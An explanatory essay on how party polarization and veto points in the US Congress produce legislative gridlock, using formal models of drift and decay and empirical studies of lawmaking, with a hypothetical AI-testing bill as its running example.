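# Can polarized legislatures regulate fast-moving technology, and what substitutes when they cannot

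## What polarization is, and how a bill becomes law in Congress

In the study of legislatures, polarization means how far apart the parties are and how united each one is. It matters for regulating technology because a new federal law in the United States usually needs votes from both parties, and a technology can change a good deal in the years it takes to get them. Gridlock is political scientists' term for a legislature's failure to pass a law on an issue on its agenda. During gridlock, federal agencies, presidents, courts, state legislatures, private standard-setters and foreign governments often do part of what a new statute would have done. These substitutes for legislation have a mixed record, and scholars dispute how much of the gridlock comes from polarization.

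### How political scientists measure polarization

The standard measure of polarization is DW-NOMINATE, a statistical procedure that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It uses only the record of who voted yes and who voted no on each roll call, not the content of the bills, to place legislators on a kind of map. According to *About the project* on Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, the closer two legislators are on the map, the more similar their voting records.

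Behind the map is a simple model of voting. Each legislator i has a most preferred policy, x, and each vote is a choice between two outcomes, y if the bill passes and n if it fails. Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski (2016), in *A House Divided?*, give the usual form:

Pr(i votes yes) = Pr( u(x − y) − u(x − n) > e )

Here u is the legislator's satisfaction, which falls with distance, and e is random error. A legislator therefore tends to vote for whichever outcome is nearer to x. The procedure estimates the positions that best reproduce members' votes and places everyone between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative). Long-serving members link one Congress to the next, which puts different years on one scale. A second dimension once captured splits within the parties over slavery or civil rights, but it now explains little. Lewis (2026), in *Polarization in Congress*, measures polarization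 as the mean first-dimension score of a chamber's Republicans minus the mean for its Democrats.

By this measure the parties have moved apart for half a century. In 1971–72 the average House Democrat scored about −0.31 and the average House Republican 0.25, according to Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022). Fifty years later the averages were −0.38 and nearly 0.51, so the gap had grown from about 0.56 to 0.89, mostly because Republicans moved right. In the early 1970s, 144 House Republicans were less conservative than the most conservative Democrat, but this overlap between the parties ended in the House in 2002 and in the Senate in 2004. By October 2025 the Senate gap exceeded 0.9 and the House gap was similar, according to Capital News Service's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025). Saunders, in *Watch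 Congress Evolve in Two and a Half Minutes*, calls the gap the widest in the 237-year series. But the low point of the mid-twentieth century was also unusual, since Lewis's figure for the House of 1879 is 0.79.

Unity within the parties has also risen. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3 percent of roll-call votes in 2025, compared with a previous record of 74.6 percent. Nominations inflate that figure, because the Senate often votes twice on the same nominee, once to end debate and once to confirm, and both votes count. Of the 577 party-line votes that Senate Republicans won that year, 338 concerned nominations rather than legislation.

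A gap of 0.9 has no natural unit and describes who votes with whom. Bateman and colleagues show that it can be badly misleading when read as a measure of policy differences. Taken literally, the scores imply that Alexander Stephens, the former vice president of the Confederacy, would have been more willing than the civil rights leader John Lewis to let the army protect Black voters at the polls in 1877. Both were Georgia Democrats, and the procedure in effect places them by party. The scores also don't show that the range of debate on civil rights has narrowed, though the Senate renewed the Voting Rights Act by 98 to 0 in 2006.

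A second difficulty is that members vote with their party for reasons other than conviction. Farina (2015), in *Congressional Polarization*, reports a count by the political scientist Frances Lee in which only a little more than 40 percent of Senate roll calls from 1981 to 2004 had ideological content. Lee attributes much of the rest to team play, the wish to see the other side lose. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020), in *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, built a voting model that separates members' own preferences from pressure by their leaders, and attributed about 65 percent of the polarization in 2018 roll calls to party discipline. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) found that using the scores to explain party loyalty inflates the relationship between the two, because both are calculated from the same votes.

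At least some of the divergence is real, because it also appears when the agenda is held fixed. *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) used surveys in which House candidates answered largely the same policy questions each year. The parties moved apart between 1996 and 2008, almost entirely because more conservative Republicans replaced moderate ones. But the growth came mostly from social issues, with little on economic or foreign policy. Much technology regulation is closer to economic policy, so the headline gap may overstate how far apart members start on it. The sample covered only about 28 percent of the representatives who served in those years, and it ends in 2008.

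When the parties oppose each other out of conviction, there may be no bill that both prefer to the existing law, but if the cause is mostly party discipline, a bill acceptable to both may still fail because one side would get the credit.

### The route of a technology bill

Take a bill that would make companies test their most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities and report the results to a federal agency. To become law, it must get past a series of veto points, which are stages or actors that can stop it. The procedure below follows the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

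When a representative introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it. A bill on AI may involve commerce, science and national security. The committee chair is the first veto point, because committees receive far more bills than they can handle and the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text. The committee's majority is the second veto point, since it must vote to send the bill on.

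Then the majority party's leaders decide whether the House will take it up. They have two main routes. One limits debate to 40 minutes and forbids amendments, but passage takes two-thirds of those voting. The other needs only a simple majority, but the House must first adopt a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for that bill. A narrow majority can lose the vote on the rule if a few of its own members oppose it. Roll Call reports that in April 2025 a small group of Republicans who wanted proxy voting for new parents joined Democrats to defeat a rule, and the House canceled the rest of its work for the week.

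The Senate has its own committees and chairs, and it also has the filibuster. On most questions, Senate rules don't let a simple majority end debate, so opponents can delay a final vote indefinitely. To end debate, sixteen senators must sign a cloture motion, which the Senate votes on two session days later, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must agree. Most bills face this requirement at least twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. A party with 53 seats needs seven votes from the other side. In the Congress of 1971, it could have sought them from members whose records overlapped with its own, but there are no such members today. Cloture also takes days of floor time, which gives a majority leader reason not to call up a contested bill at all.

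Both chambers must pass identical text, so if the Senate has changed the bill, negotiators have to reconcile the versions and each chamber votes again. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. According to the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, presidents have vetoed about 3 percent of the bills Congress has passed since 1789, and Congress has overridden under 5 percent of those vetoes. These figures understate the veto's power, because Congress usually rewrites a bill beforehand to suit the president. The president and Congress are also at odds more often now. Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, calculates that the parties shared control of the elected branches 20 percent of the time from 1900 to 1968, and 69 percent from Richard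 Nixon's presidency through Donald Trump's first term. If the bill has not cleared every stage when the two-year Congress ends, its sponsors must start again.

Few rich democracies have as many hurdles to passing a law as the United States. By the Roosevelt Institute's count, most of the long-established ones, including Britain, Norway and Sweden, have only one institution that can veto national policy. Polarized parties in such a system can still pass laws because the governing side doesn't need the opposition's help.

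### Two ways round

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The committees then write the provisions, and a limit on Senate debate prevents a filibuster. The large tax law of 2025 passed this way without any Democratic votes, after a session of 43 Senate roll calls. The Byrd rule restricts what these bills can cover. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. Congress could use reconciliation to fund a testing agency, but almost certainly not to require companies to run the tests.

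The other way is to attach the measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defense or spending bill. The veto points all remain, but blocking the package means blocking soldiers' pay or government funding. Senate rules help because they allow most amendments to be unrelated to the bill's subject. But a few leaders and committee chairs settle the final text, often late, and the easiest way for them to protect the main bill is to drop any addition that threatens it. Must-pass bills also do not always pass on time. A funding dispute had shut down much of the government for more than three weeks when Capital News Service published its figures.

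### What a statute leaves to agencies and states

Congress can leave the details of a law to an agency by delegating, which means giving the agency the power to write binding rules within limits set by the statute. In the AI example, the law might require "adequate testing" and leave the agency to define the tests and revise them as systems change. Congress usually regulates this way. Farhang examined the significant regulatory laws of 1947 to 2008 and found that 88 percent of their commands came with some agency power to make rules, impose sanctions or decide cases. Delegation also makes old statutes important during gridlock, because an agency can keep making rules under a law that Congress can no longer amend, as long as the law's existing wording allows them.

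Congress must also decide whether to preempt state law, which means overriding it, or set a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. If a state already requires outside audits of AI systems, a preemptive federal testing law could void that requirement, while a floor would leave it in place. Companies that sell nationwide tend to want preemption, and states with strict laws tend to resist it. Two members who agree on the testing duty can therefore still vote differently on the bill because they disagree about preemption.

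### The timing problem

New technology is hard to regulate even when legislators agree. One reason is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, firms and users have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

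Legal scholars write of a related "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. More research and early monitoring help with the dilemma, whereas the pacing problem calls for rules that are quick to update. Polarization makes both worse by adding years between when the harm becomes clear and when a law takes effect, and during those years the technology becomes entrenched.

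### Other reasons Congress does not act

Congress can fail to act because nobody knows what harms a technology will cause, which has little to do with parties. If experts themselves disagree about what a system can do, waiting may be sensible. Congress can also fail to act because it lacks expertise. In that case the knowledge exists, but lawmakers have too few people to supply and interpret it. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

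Lobbying can also stop a bill without polarization. An industry that likes the existing law has to block a bill at only one veto point, and the Roosevelt Institute argues that the large number of veto points gives such groups many places to try. Lobbying also shapes the laws that pass. Hedge funds, insurers and mutual funds escaped major changes in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. Disputes over which committee handles a subject can also stop a bill, even if both committee chairs belong to the same party.

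The effect of close competition for control of Congress is harder to isolate. Lee told Terp, the University of Maryland's magazine, that when either party might win the next election, both prefer to "kick the can down the road" and hope for a stronger position in two years. That would discourage deals even between parties with similar aims.

The stage at which a bill stopped is some evidence of whether polarization was the cause. Polarization is the most likely cause when a bill has majority support in both chambers but falls short of 60 Senate votes along party lines. It is a poor explanation when a bill has sponsors from both parties but a single chair never schedules it, or when a bill splits the majority party. Most bills fail without a recorded vote, so the cause can be disputed, but comparisons help. If Congress also failed to act on the same kind of problem when the parties overlapped,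 or if polarized legislatures with fewer veto points did act, then distance between the parties cannot be the whole explanation.

### Five tests for a substitute

Whatever the reason for inaction, the practical matter is how well something else can do the job. Five tests serve for the comparison:

- Speed is the time from a recognized problem to a rule in force.
- Reach is the range of people and companies the rule binds.
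- Force is what a breach costs.
- Durability is the rule's ability to survive elections and court review.
- Technical fit is the ease of updating the rule as the technology changes.

A federal statute is the natural benchmark because it can bind every company in the national market and carry heavy penalties. It is also durable because a later majority that wants to repeal it must get past the same veto points that its supporters did. Those veto points make a statute as slow to correct as it is to pass. If Congress writes a technical threshold into the text instead of delegating it, the threshold stays there until another bill becomes law.

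## Why a divided legislature leaves laws out of date

A law's effects can change even if nobody amends it, because the world around it changes. When the effects shift to the left or right, so that some people gain what others lose, political scientists call it policy drift. When the law works less well for everyone, *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) calls it policy decay. The paper's example of drift is the minimum wage. Inflation lowers its real value, and since low-wage workers lose what their employers gain, the two sides' representatives can't agree to restore it. The paper's example of decay is early twentieth-century traffic law. As cars spread through American cities, they killed thousands of children, and all sides agreed that the rules needed updating, though the new rules favored drivers over pedestrians. Polarization makes drift harder to correct, but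 its effect on decay is less obvious.

### The gridlock interval

The standard theory of congressional gridlock comes from Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998). Krehbiel argues that the vote that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto matters more than the one that gives a bill a simple majority. He therefore considers gridlock normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

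As in the voting model behind DW-NOMINATE, legislators favor whichever option is nearer to their most preferred policy, or ideal point, but here the options are a bill and the existing law, and all positions lie on a single line from left to right. A bill that moves policy to the right loses the leftmost of the 100 senators first, so it needs the 41st senator from the left to reach 60 votes, while a bill that moves policy to the left needs the 60th. If the existing law lies between these two senators' ideal points, any move to the right makes the 41st worse off and any move to the left makes the 60th worse off, so no bill can get 60 votes. The range between the two ideal points is the gridlock interval, and the legislators at its ends are the pivots.

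A president who is further from the center than the pivot on the same side can widen the interval with the veto. The edge on that side moves out to the president's ideal point or to that of the legislator whose vote completes a two-thirds override, whichever is nearer the center. Party leaders can also widen the interval, as Freeman and Spence (2014) show in *Old Statutes, New Problems*. If the majority's leaders won't schedule bills that most of their party opposes, the edge on their side moves out to the party's median member.

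Polarization widens the interval by moving the pivots apart. Suppose policy runs from 0 to 100, the median legislator and the law are both at 50, and a new technology shifts the law's effects to 62. If the interval runs from 45 to 55, the right-hand pivot, at 55, is closer to 50 than to 62. That legislator votes to return to 50, and Congress passes a new law. If the interval runs from 30 to 70, the right-hand pivot, at 70, is closer to 62 and blocks the correction, although the median legislator wants it.

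Even when drift is large enough to produce a new law, the correction may be partial. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, state the rule. Let s be the position to which the law has drifted, r the right-hand pivot and m the median legislator. Then for any s to the right of r:

new law = max(m, 2r − s)

If the law in the polarized legislature drifts to 75, it is 5 points from the pivot at 70, who will reject any replacement more than 5 points away on the other side. The new law therefore lands at 65, which is inside the interval, so it stays there.

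The theory also assumes that existing law continues if a bill fails. Ryan and Minkoff point out in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process* that must-pass spending bills are different. If one fails, funding drops to zero, which almost every pivotal legislator dislikes more than a compromise. They found that spending laws get longer as the gridlock interval widens, which they take as a sign that Congress is using them to make more policy. But in 2013, House Republicans attached provisions to defund or delay the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Senate Democrats and the president cared too much about that law to give way, and the government shut down.

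### When one party has enough seats

Distance between the parties matters less when one of them can nearly pass laws alone. If the president's party holds 60 Senate seats and stays united, the other party can't sustain a filibuster, however far apart the two are. Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, tested this on 230 major proposals from 1975 to 1998, of which 49 failed. Jones measured polarization separately for each bill, as the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who voted yes on the final vote.

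When the president's party held 41 percent of Senate seats, failure became more likely than passage once the gap between the parties' votes exceeded 48 points. At 51 percent of seats, the threshold was 71 points. At 61 percent, passage was always more likely, however polarized the vote. Divided government, in which the president's party lacks a majority in at least one chamber, had no separate effect once the equation included polarization and seats. Under the same equation, a pure party-line vote would have a roughly 70 percent chance of failure if the president's party held 53 seats.

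Jones had to leave out about a third of the proposals because they never got a recorded vote in both chambers. A rough check suggested that including them wouldn't have changed the result. Still, the study provides little evidence about bills that a committee chair shelved for reasons unrelated to party.

### How decay makes room for a deal

Pivotal politics has trouble explaining why Congress keeps amending laws that already lie inside the gridlock interval. Callander and Martin explain it by giving each policy a quality as well as a position. Take one party with its ideal point at 0 and another at 10, and let the party at 10 control the agenda, so that it makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses. If x is the law's position and q its quality, the parties' satisfaction is:

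party at 0: −x² + q

party at 10: −(x − 10)² + q

Each party loses the square of the distance between its preferred policy and the law, and both lose equally when the law's quality falls. Quality is 0 when the law works as well as it can, and decay makes it negative. Suppose the law is at position 5 and then decays by 11 units.

| Outcome | Party at 0 | Party at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at 5, working fully | −25 | −25 |
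| Law at 5, after decay of 11 | −36 | −36 |
| New law at 6, working fully | −36 | −16 |

The party at 0 will accept a move to 6 because its loss there, 36, equals its loss under the decayed law, 25 + 11. The party at 10 is much better off. In the pivotal politics model this law could not pass, because 5 lies between the two ideal points and any move away from it hurts one of the parties.

In general, decay of size d lets the agenda-setting party move the law from x to √(x² + d), until it reaches 10. If the law decays by 11 units each period, it moves from 5 to 6, then 6.9, then 7.6, and reaches 10 in the seventh period. The steps shrink because each further point hurts the party at 0 more than the last. Both parties would prefer to fix the law permanently at some point in between, but the party at 10 can't credibly promise to stop using new decay as leverage.

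In this simple version Congress repairs every law immediately, which Callander and Martin admit is too much lawmaking, so they add obstacles. One is that drafting and passing a bill takes effort, so the agenda setter waits until enough decay has built up to justify it. Another is unequal information. Federal agencies often notice that a law is failing before Congress does, so Congress may not know how much the president would concede for a repair and may ask for too much. The president is most likely to refuse when the new decay is small, which is why a slow crisis can build up for years when a sudden one would get a quick response.

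A party may also reject a plainly better law because of how it expects the law to change later. Suppose one technical approach works far better than any other but lies on the agenda setter's side of the policy spectrum. The other party would gain from adopting it today, but can rationally refuse because it expects the agenda setter to use the law's later decay to move it further toward the agenda setter's side.

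### When the opposition gains by refusing

*Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) adds competition for power. If the opposition refuses an offer, the decay remains, voters blame the governing party, and, in the main version of the model, the opposition takes over the agenda. The opposition therefore has a reason to refuse that is separate from the content of the offer.

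In a simple case, winning the agenda is worth a fixed 10 units to the opposition at 0. With the law at 5 and decay of 11, refusing gives the opposition −25 − 11 + 10 = −26, so the highest position it will accept falls from 6 to about 5.1. With decay of 3, refusing gives it −18 and the limit is 4.2, so the governing party has to move the law toward the opposition to keep power. With decay of 50, the opposition will accept anything up to 8.1, because keeping the outdated law would be much worse for it.

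Callander and Martin expect many small concessions to the opposition and occasional large jumps toward the governing party, because in their model small amounts of decay are common and large ones are rare. In their baseline calculation, a governing party whose law is already at its ideal point has to make a concession more than 94 percent of the time. Controlling the agenda is still worthwhile on average, because the rare jumps are large. In the full model, the value of power isn't fixed, because unrepaired decay gives the next agenda setter leverage. Callander and Martin therefore can't prove which side gains when the amount of decay is medium.

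Sometimes the two sides cannot reach a deal. Suppose the law is at 1, close to what the opposition wants, and decay is 2. Refusing is worth −1 − 2 + 10 = 7 to the opposition, while even a perfect law at its ideal point is worth 0. The opposition refuses, and both sides are left with a law that either could have repaired with no effort or expense. Obstruction is most likely when decay is small and the law already suits the opposition, because the governing party then has little to offer. If the law were far from the opposition's ideal point, a policy concession could win its vote.

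The paper's main example is the border security bill of 2024. President Biden accepted limits on asylum claims and more detention, and a Republican senator, James Lankford, led the negotiations for his party. Senate Republicans blocked the bill in February after Donald Trump, then their presumptive presidential nominee, said that passing it would help Biden in the election. In May all but one of them voted against it. These events fit the model, but they don't establish that the motive was only electoral, because Republicans could also expect to write a stricter law if they won.

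In the 2025 model, polarization leaves less decay unrepaired, because when the parties are further apart, the governing party has more policy to trade for the opposition's vote. When the distance between the parties' ideal points rose from 0.75 to 1.25 in simulations, their average loss relative to a permanent, fully working compromise fell by more than a third. Both parties were still worse off in total, since any compromise was further from what each wanted. The result contradicts pivotal politics, but it depends on parties being willing to trade ideology for a law that works, which a party that votes against the other side out of team loyalty would not do.

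### Problems with the assumptions

All these models put ideology on one line, but technology bills often don't fit on it. A member may want both strict testing of AI systems and to leave the matter to the states. When a bill covers several issues, members can trade votes across them, and the outcome can move away from the median legislator's position on any one issue. The evidence suggests that the line works only for some laws. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, note that the theory's central prediction, that fewer laws pass when the interval is wider, had lacked strong empirical support. They found results consistent with it after separating landmark laws that involve ideology from those that don't. If the parties have not yet taken sides on a new technology, the width of the interval may therefore be a poor guide to a bill's chances.

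The obstruction model also depends on voters noticing decay and blaming the governing party. Callander and Martin cite research showing that voters punish incumbents even for events outside their control. But Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, report that organized groups usually push to update a law and that voters are seldom the main force. To assign blame, voters would have to work out what would have happened if Congress had acted. Galvin and Hacker studied drift, but voters face the same difficulty with decay. They could see disorder at the border, but few would notice that a privacy statute's definitions no longer match how companies collect data. When Callander and Martin weakened the link between decay and losing power in their model, the opposition obstructed less.

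The models of decay also assume that lawmakers know how to repair a law and can do so immediately. The Collingridge dilemma makes this doubtful for a new technology.

It can also be hard to tell decay from drift. Callander and Martin give copyright law as an example of decay, because it was written in the twentieth century without the training of language models in mind. But if the old law lets developers train on books without paying, the developers gain at least part of what writers lose, and so have a reason to defend the law. Blocking an update also attracts less attention than passing one, as Galvin and Hacker point out. Much outdated technology law probably combines a loss for everyone with a gain for someone, and the gain makes the law harder to change than if it had only decayed.

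### What the models predict for a technology that changes fast

In pivotal politics, the speed of change and the width of the interval together determine how long Congress waits. Suppose a technology pushes a law's effects 4 points to the right each year, starting from 50. With an interval of 45 to 55, Congress first acts after two years and then keeps the law between 52 and 58. With an interval of 30 to 70, it first acts after six years and moves the law back only to 66. It amends the law every second year after that, but never brings it closer to the center. If the technology moves twice as fast, the waits before Congress first acts fall to one year and three years. Faster change makes Congress act sooner, but a polarized Congress, which has a wider interval, still acts later and leaves the law further from the center.

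In the 2016 model of decay, legislatures are more likely to repair a law after a sudden failure. If a cyberattack showed that a security law no longer protected anyone, both parties would want to repair it, and the agenda-setting party would get most of the policy gains. The same law could go unrepaired for years if it lost its value gradually.

When the opposition can obstruct, faster decay makes matters worse because it makes controlling the agenda more valuable, which gives the opposition more reason to refuse to compromise. When Callander and Martin tripled average decay in their simulations, the parties' average loss relative to a permanent compromise rose about sixfold.

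A legislature can try to avoid the problem by writing laws that update themselves, as Congress did when it tied benefits from Social Security, the federal pension program, to inflation. This works because a price index measures the change reasonably well, but few other kinds of change have such an index. A legislature can also delegate to an agency before anyone knows which way the law will drift. Callander and Krehbiel show that the pivotal legislators on both sides can prefer this, even if they agree on no specific policy, because an agency can cancel out drift in either direction. The supermajority rule that blocks new statutes then protects the agency, since the side that later gains from drift can't easily take the power back. However, delegation can weaken whoever controls the agenda, because that person gains leverage when old laws go unrepaired. Callander and Martin therefore argue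 that the agenda setter has a reason to burden agencies with procedures that keep them from adapting those laws on their own.

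## Whether polarized Congresses pass fewer laws

If polarization widens the gridlock interval, Congress should pass fewer laws as the parties move apart. The simplest measure, the number of public laws, fell from 906 in 1947–48 to 362 in 2021–22, according to Brookings' *Congressional Workload, 80th-117th Congresses, 1947-2022* (2024). But the total length of those laws rose from 2,236 pages to 8,742, so the average law grew from 2.5 pages to 24. Political scientists disagree about whether Congress does less than it used to, and much of the dispute is about what to count.

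### Laws and pages

Laws have grown longer partly because Congress now combines many measures in a single text, known as an omnibus law. The National Archives' *Public Laws* lists 77 laws, totaling 1,126 pages, for 2026 up to November 23. Four spending laws fill 71 percent of those pages, and most of the others are three pages or shorter.

Neither number is a good measure of importance. In April 2026 Congress twice extended the government's power to monitor the communications of foreigners abroad, first to the end of the month and again when that extension expired. These extensions count as two laws and take up three pages in total.

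The Congresses of 2019–20 and 2021–22 each set a record for pages of law, but the volume has since dropped. The 2023–24 Congress passed 274 laws totaling 4,350 pages, according to the session lists in the National Archives' *118th Congress*, about half the pages of the Congress before. The next Congress had passed 149 laws totaling 3,134 pages by late November 2026. Its total may still grow a good deal before the session ends in January. The 2023–24 Congress passed about three-fifths of its laws after late October of its second year, when the count stood at 106, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024).

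The same year can look productive or unproductive depending on the measure. The Fulcrum's opinion piece *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* (2025) pointed to 1,976 pages of new law. Mediaite's *Congress Sets Records in 2025 for Longest Shutdown, Fewest Bills, Retirements* (2025) reported that The Washington Post had counted 38 laws by December 22 and called it a modern low for the first year of a presidency.

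### Divided government and important laws

One way around the problem is to count only important laws. The political scientist David Mayhew did this in *Divided We Govern* (1991), which tested the common belief that Congress gets little done under divided government. As Binder explains in *The Dysfunctional Congress* (2015), Mayhew chose the laws in two stages, first from judgments made at the time and then from the later judgments of policy specialists. From 1947 to 1990, Congress passed an average of 13 major laws when one party controlled everything and 12 when control was divided, according to Time's *Will a Divided Congress Mean Gridlock?*

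Later studies found a larger effect. In *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945–94*, Howell, Adler, Cameron and colleagues (2000) sorted all 17,663 public laws from those years into four levels of significance. Divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30 percent, had no substantial effect on the number of laws one level down, and increased the number of trivial ones. They argue that Mayhew found no difference because his list mixed landmark laws with lesser ones. Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer examined Congresses back to 1789 and found that one-party control added about four significant laws per Congress in the twentieth century. But one-party control couldn't explain the long-run trends. For example, Richard Nixon got far more legislation from a Democratic Congress in 1969 than William McKinley got from a Republican one in 1897.

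Divided government is also different from polarization. Nixon faced an opposition Congress when the parties still overlapped, and Mayhew's original data stop in 1990, before most of the parties' recent divergence. Jones's study of major proposals, which also measured polarization, found no separate effect of divided government. Farhang cites work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which more polarized Congresses passed fewer significant laws.

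### The share of issues left unresolved

Even a good count of important laws can't show whether Congress is keeping up, because the number of problems changes too. In *Polarized We Govern?*, Binder (2014) therefore measured gridlock as the share of major issues that Congress left unresolved. Using unsigned New York Times editorials from 1947 to 2012, Binder counted a legislative issue as major if the editorials discussed it at least four times during one Congress. Binder then used news coverage and congressional documents to determine whether Congress and the president had acted on it.

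On Binder's chart, the unresolved share starts below 30 percent in 1947–48. In 2011–12 it was 71 percent, roughly tied with 1999–2000 for the highest in the series. Brookings, the think tank that published the paper, gives 75 percent in its online summary, but the figure in the paper is 71 percent.

The share of major issues left unresolved did not rise steadily. It fell to 34 percent in 2001–02, when Congress acted on all eight of the major issues that arose from the September 11 attacks. Without those eight, it would have been just under half. In 2003–04 it was 60 percent, although Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. The average under one-party control since World War II was 40 percent.

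Binder's statistical model links gridlock to polarization, to disagreement between the House and the Senate, and, more weakly, to divided government. An earlier version of the work, *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* (1999), suggested that conflict within Congress might matter more than conflict with the president. When Binder fitted the model only to the years before 2001 and used it to predict the next six Congresses, the average error was about one issue. This suggests that recent gridlock has much the same causes as earlier gridlock, but with more polarization. However, the model underestimated gridlock in 2011–12.

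The main objection is to the list of issues, which gridlock itself may lengthen because an editorial board may keep writing about a problem Congress hasn't solved. The number of major issues did jump after 2000. Binder checked that the newspaper was not simply running more editorials, but accepts that unresolved issues such as immigration probably increased the total. The list also reflects one newspaper's view of what needs a law, and a legislator who thinks the existing law is fine would not regard inaction as failure.

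Other choices make the gridlock score too low. Binder counted a 2012 highway law as a success, though it lasted two years instead of the usual six and left the highway fund's finances unsettled. She also counted the 2011 deficit agreement, although it relied on a special committee that then failed to agree on any savings.

For technology, the four-editorial threshold may matter more than any of this. Congress left unresolved about 54 percent of the issues that the newspaper mentioned only once, compared with 43 percent of those it mentioned five or more times. Binder's explanation is that minor issues have few champions in Congress. Updating a statute whose definitions no longer fit current software is likely to be a minor issue, and the headline score leaves those out.

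### Fewer laws with more in them

Farhang had coders count the regulatory commands in the significant laws that Mayhew listed for 1947 to 2008. A command is a specific thing that people or companies must or must not do. Of the 366 laws, 217 contained at least one. The number of significant regulatory laws fell after about 1970, but the estimated number of commands per Congress rose 62 percent, from 159 in 1969 to 258 in 2008.

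The commands also became more detailed. Farhang gives the example of a 1949 law that required overtime pay of at least one and a half times an employee's "regular rate". The command takes up six lines, and the definition and exemptions take up another 144. Farhang counted the words in such passages and found that they increased by more than 62 percent. Other studies suggest that one reason is that legislators don't trust the agencies to carry out the law as intended when the president belongs to the other party, so they settle more of the policy themselves.

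This is evidence against the idea that Congress has stopped regulating. But a count of commands gives a reporting deadline the same weight as a ban on a dangerous product, and it doesn't show whether the commands dealt with new problems or added detail to old programs. More detail also makes a law harder to update when technology changes. The data end in 2008, so they miss the most polarized years.

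In *Measuring the stasis*, Brock and Mallinson (2024) measured how unevenly policy changes using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most changes are tiny and a few are huge. Between 1948 and 2020, as polarization increased, kurtosis rose for changes in the federal budget but fell for the number of laws passed each year. They conclude that polarization has led to longer periods of little change, interrupted by larger shifts, and to "fewer, higher-stakes public laws". In Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier*, Brock said that "gridlock" does not accurately describe this pattern.

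The evidence that the stakes are higher comes mainly from the budget. The figures on laws exclude symbolic ones, such as those that rename post offices, but otherwise count all laws equally. A large swing in spending doesn't show that Congress made a comparable change in regulation. The study also measures kurtosis in five-year windows that each share four years with the next, so 73 years of data contain only about 14 separate periods, which is not many for testing a correlation between two long trends.

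### How majority parties pass their priorities

Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, took their list of issues from the parties' own leaders. They read the opening speeches of every House Speaker and Senate majority leader from 1985 onward and added the bills in the low numbers that leaders reserve for their priorities. This produced 312 priorities through 2024. Congress passed a law on 152 of them, by four routes:

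- In 54 percent of the successes, the majority party began with a partisan proposal and then backed down on the most contentious parts to win votes from the minority.
- In 33 percent, it sought broad support from the start.
- In 8 percent, it traded, adding items that the minority wanted.
- In 14 percent, it passed the law over strong minority opposition and made no significant concessions.

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some laws took more than one route. In 78 percent of the successes, most of the opposition party voted yes in at least one chamber. The mix of routes has hardly changed since the 1980s, which Curry and Lee take as evidence that Congress still solves problems by getting the parties to agree.

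That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it covers only the bills that passed. Outside the special procedures, a bill usually needs 60 senators, so the laws that pass will have support from both parties even if polarization kills every bill that cannot attract it. The 160 priorities that failed are better evidence of polarization's effect. Congress passed no law on half of its majority leaders' stated top priorities, and the majority got what it wanted without significant concessions on only about 7 percent of them.

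Successes in these data can also be small, because Curry and Lee count a priority as enacted if Congress passed a law on the issue. In more than half of those cases, the majority had given up some of its proposal. In a technology bill, it might give up a contentious part such as the penalty or the right to sue.

Their case studies help explain when a deal is possible. In March 2020, Senate Republicans proposed about $1 trillion in pandemic aid. Democrats asked for higher unemployment benefits and more money for hospitals and states, and the final law authorized $2.2 trillion because it included both parties' main requests. By December, the parties could no longer combine their requests this way. Republicans wanted to protect businesses from pandemic lawsuits, Democrats wanted more aid for state and local governments, and neither side would accept the other's demand, so they dropped both and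 passed the rest of the package.

Narrowing a bill worked in 2022, when Congress rewrote the 1887 law on counting presidential electoral votes. The senators who negotiated the bill left out other election reforms, and it passed as part of a year-end spending law after more than a year of talks. Technology bills probably resemble the lawsuit dispute more often than the aid package. Negotiators can add money for both sides, but it's harder to compromise on whether a company is liable.

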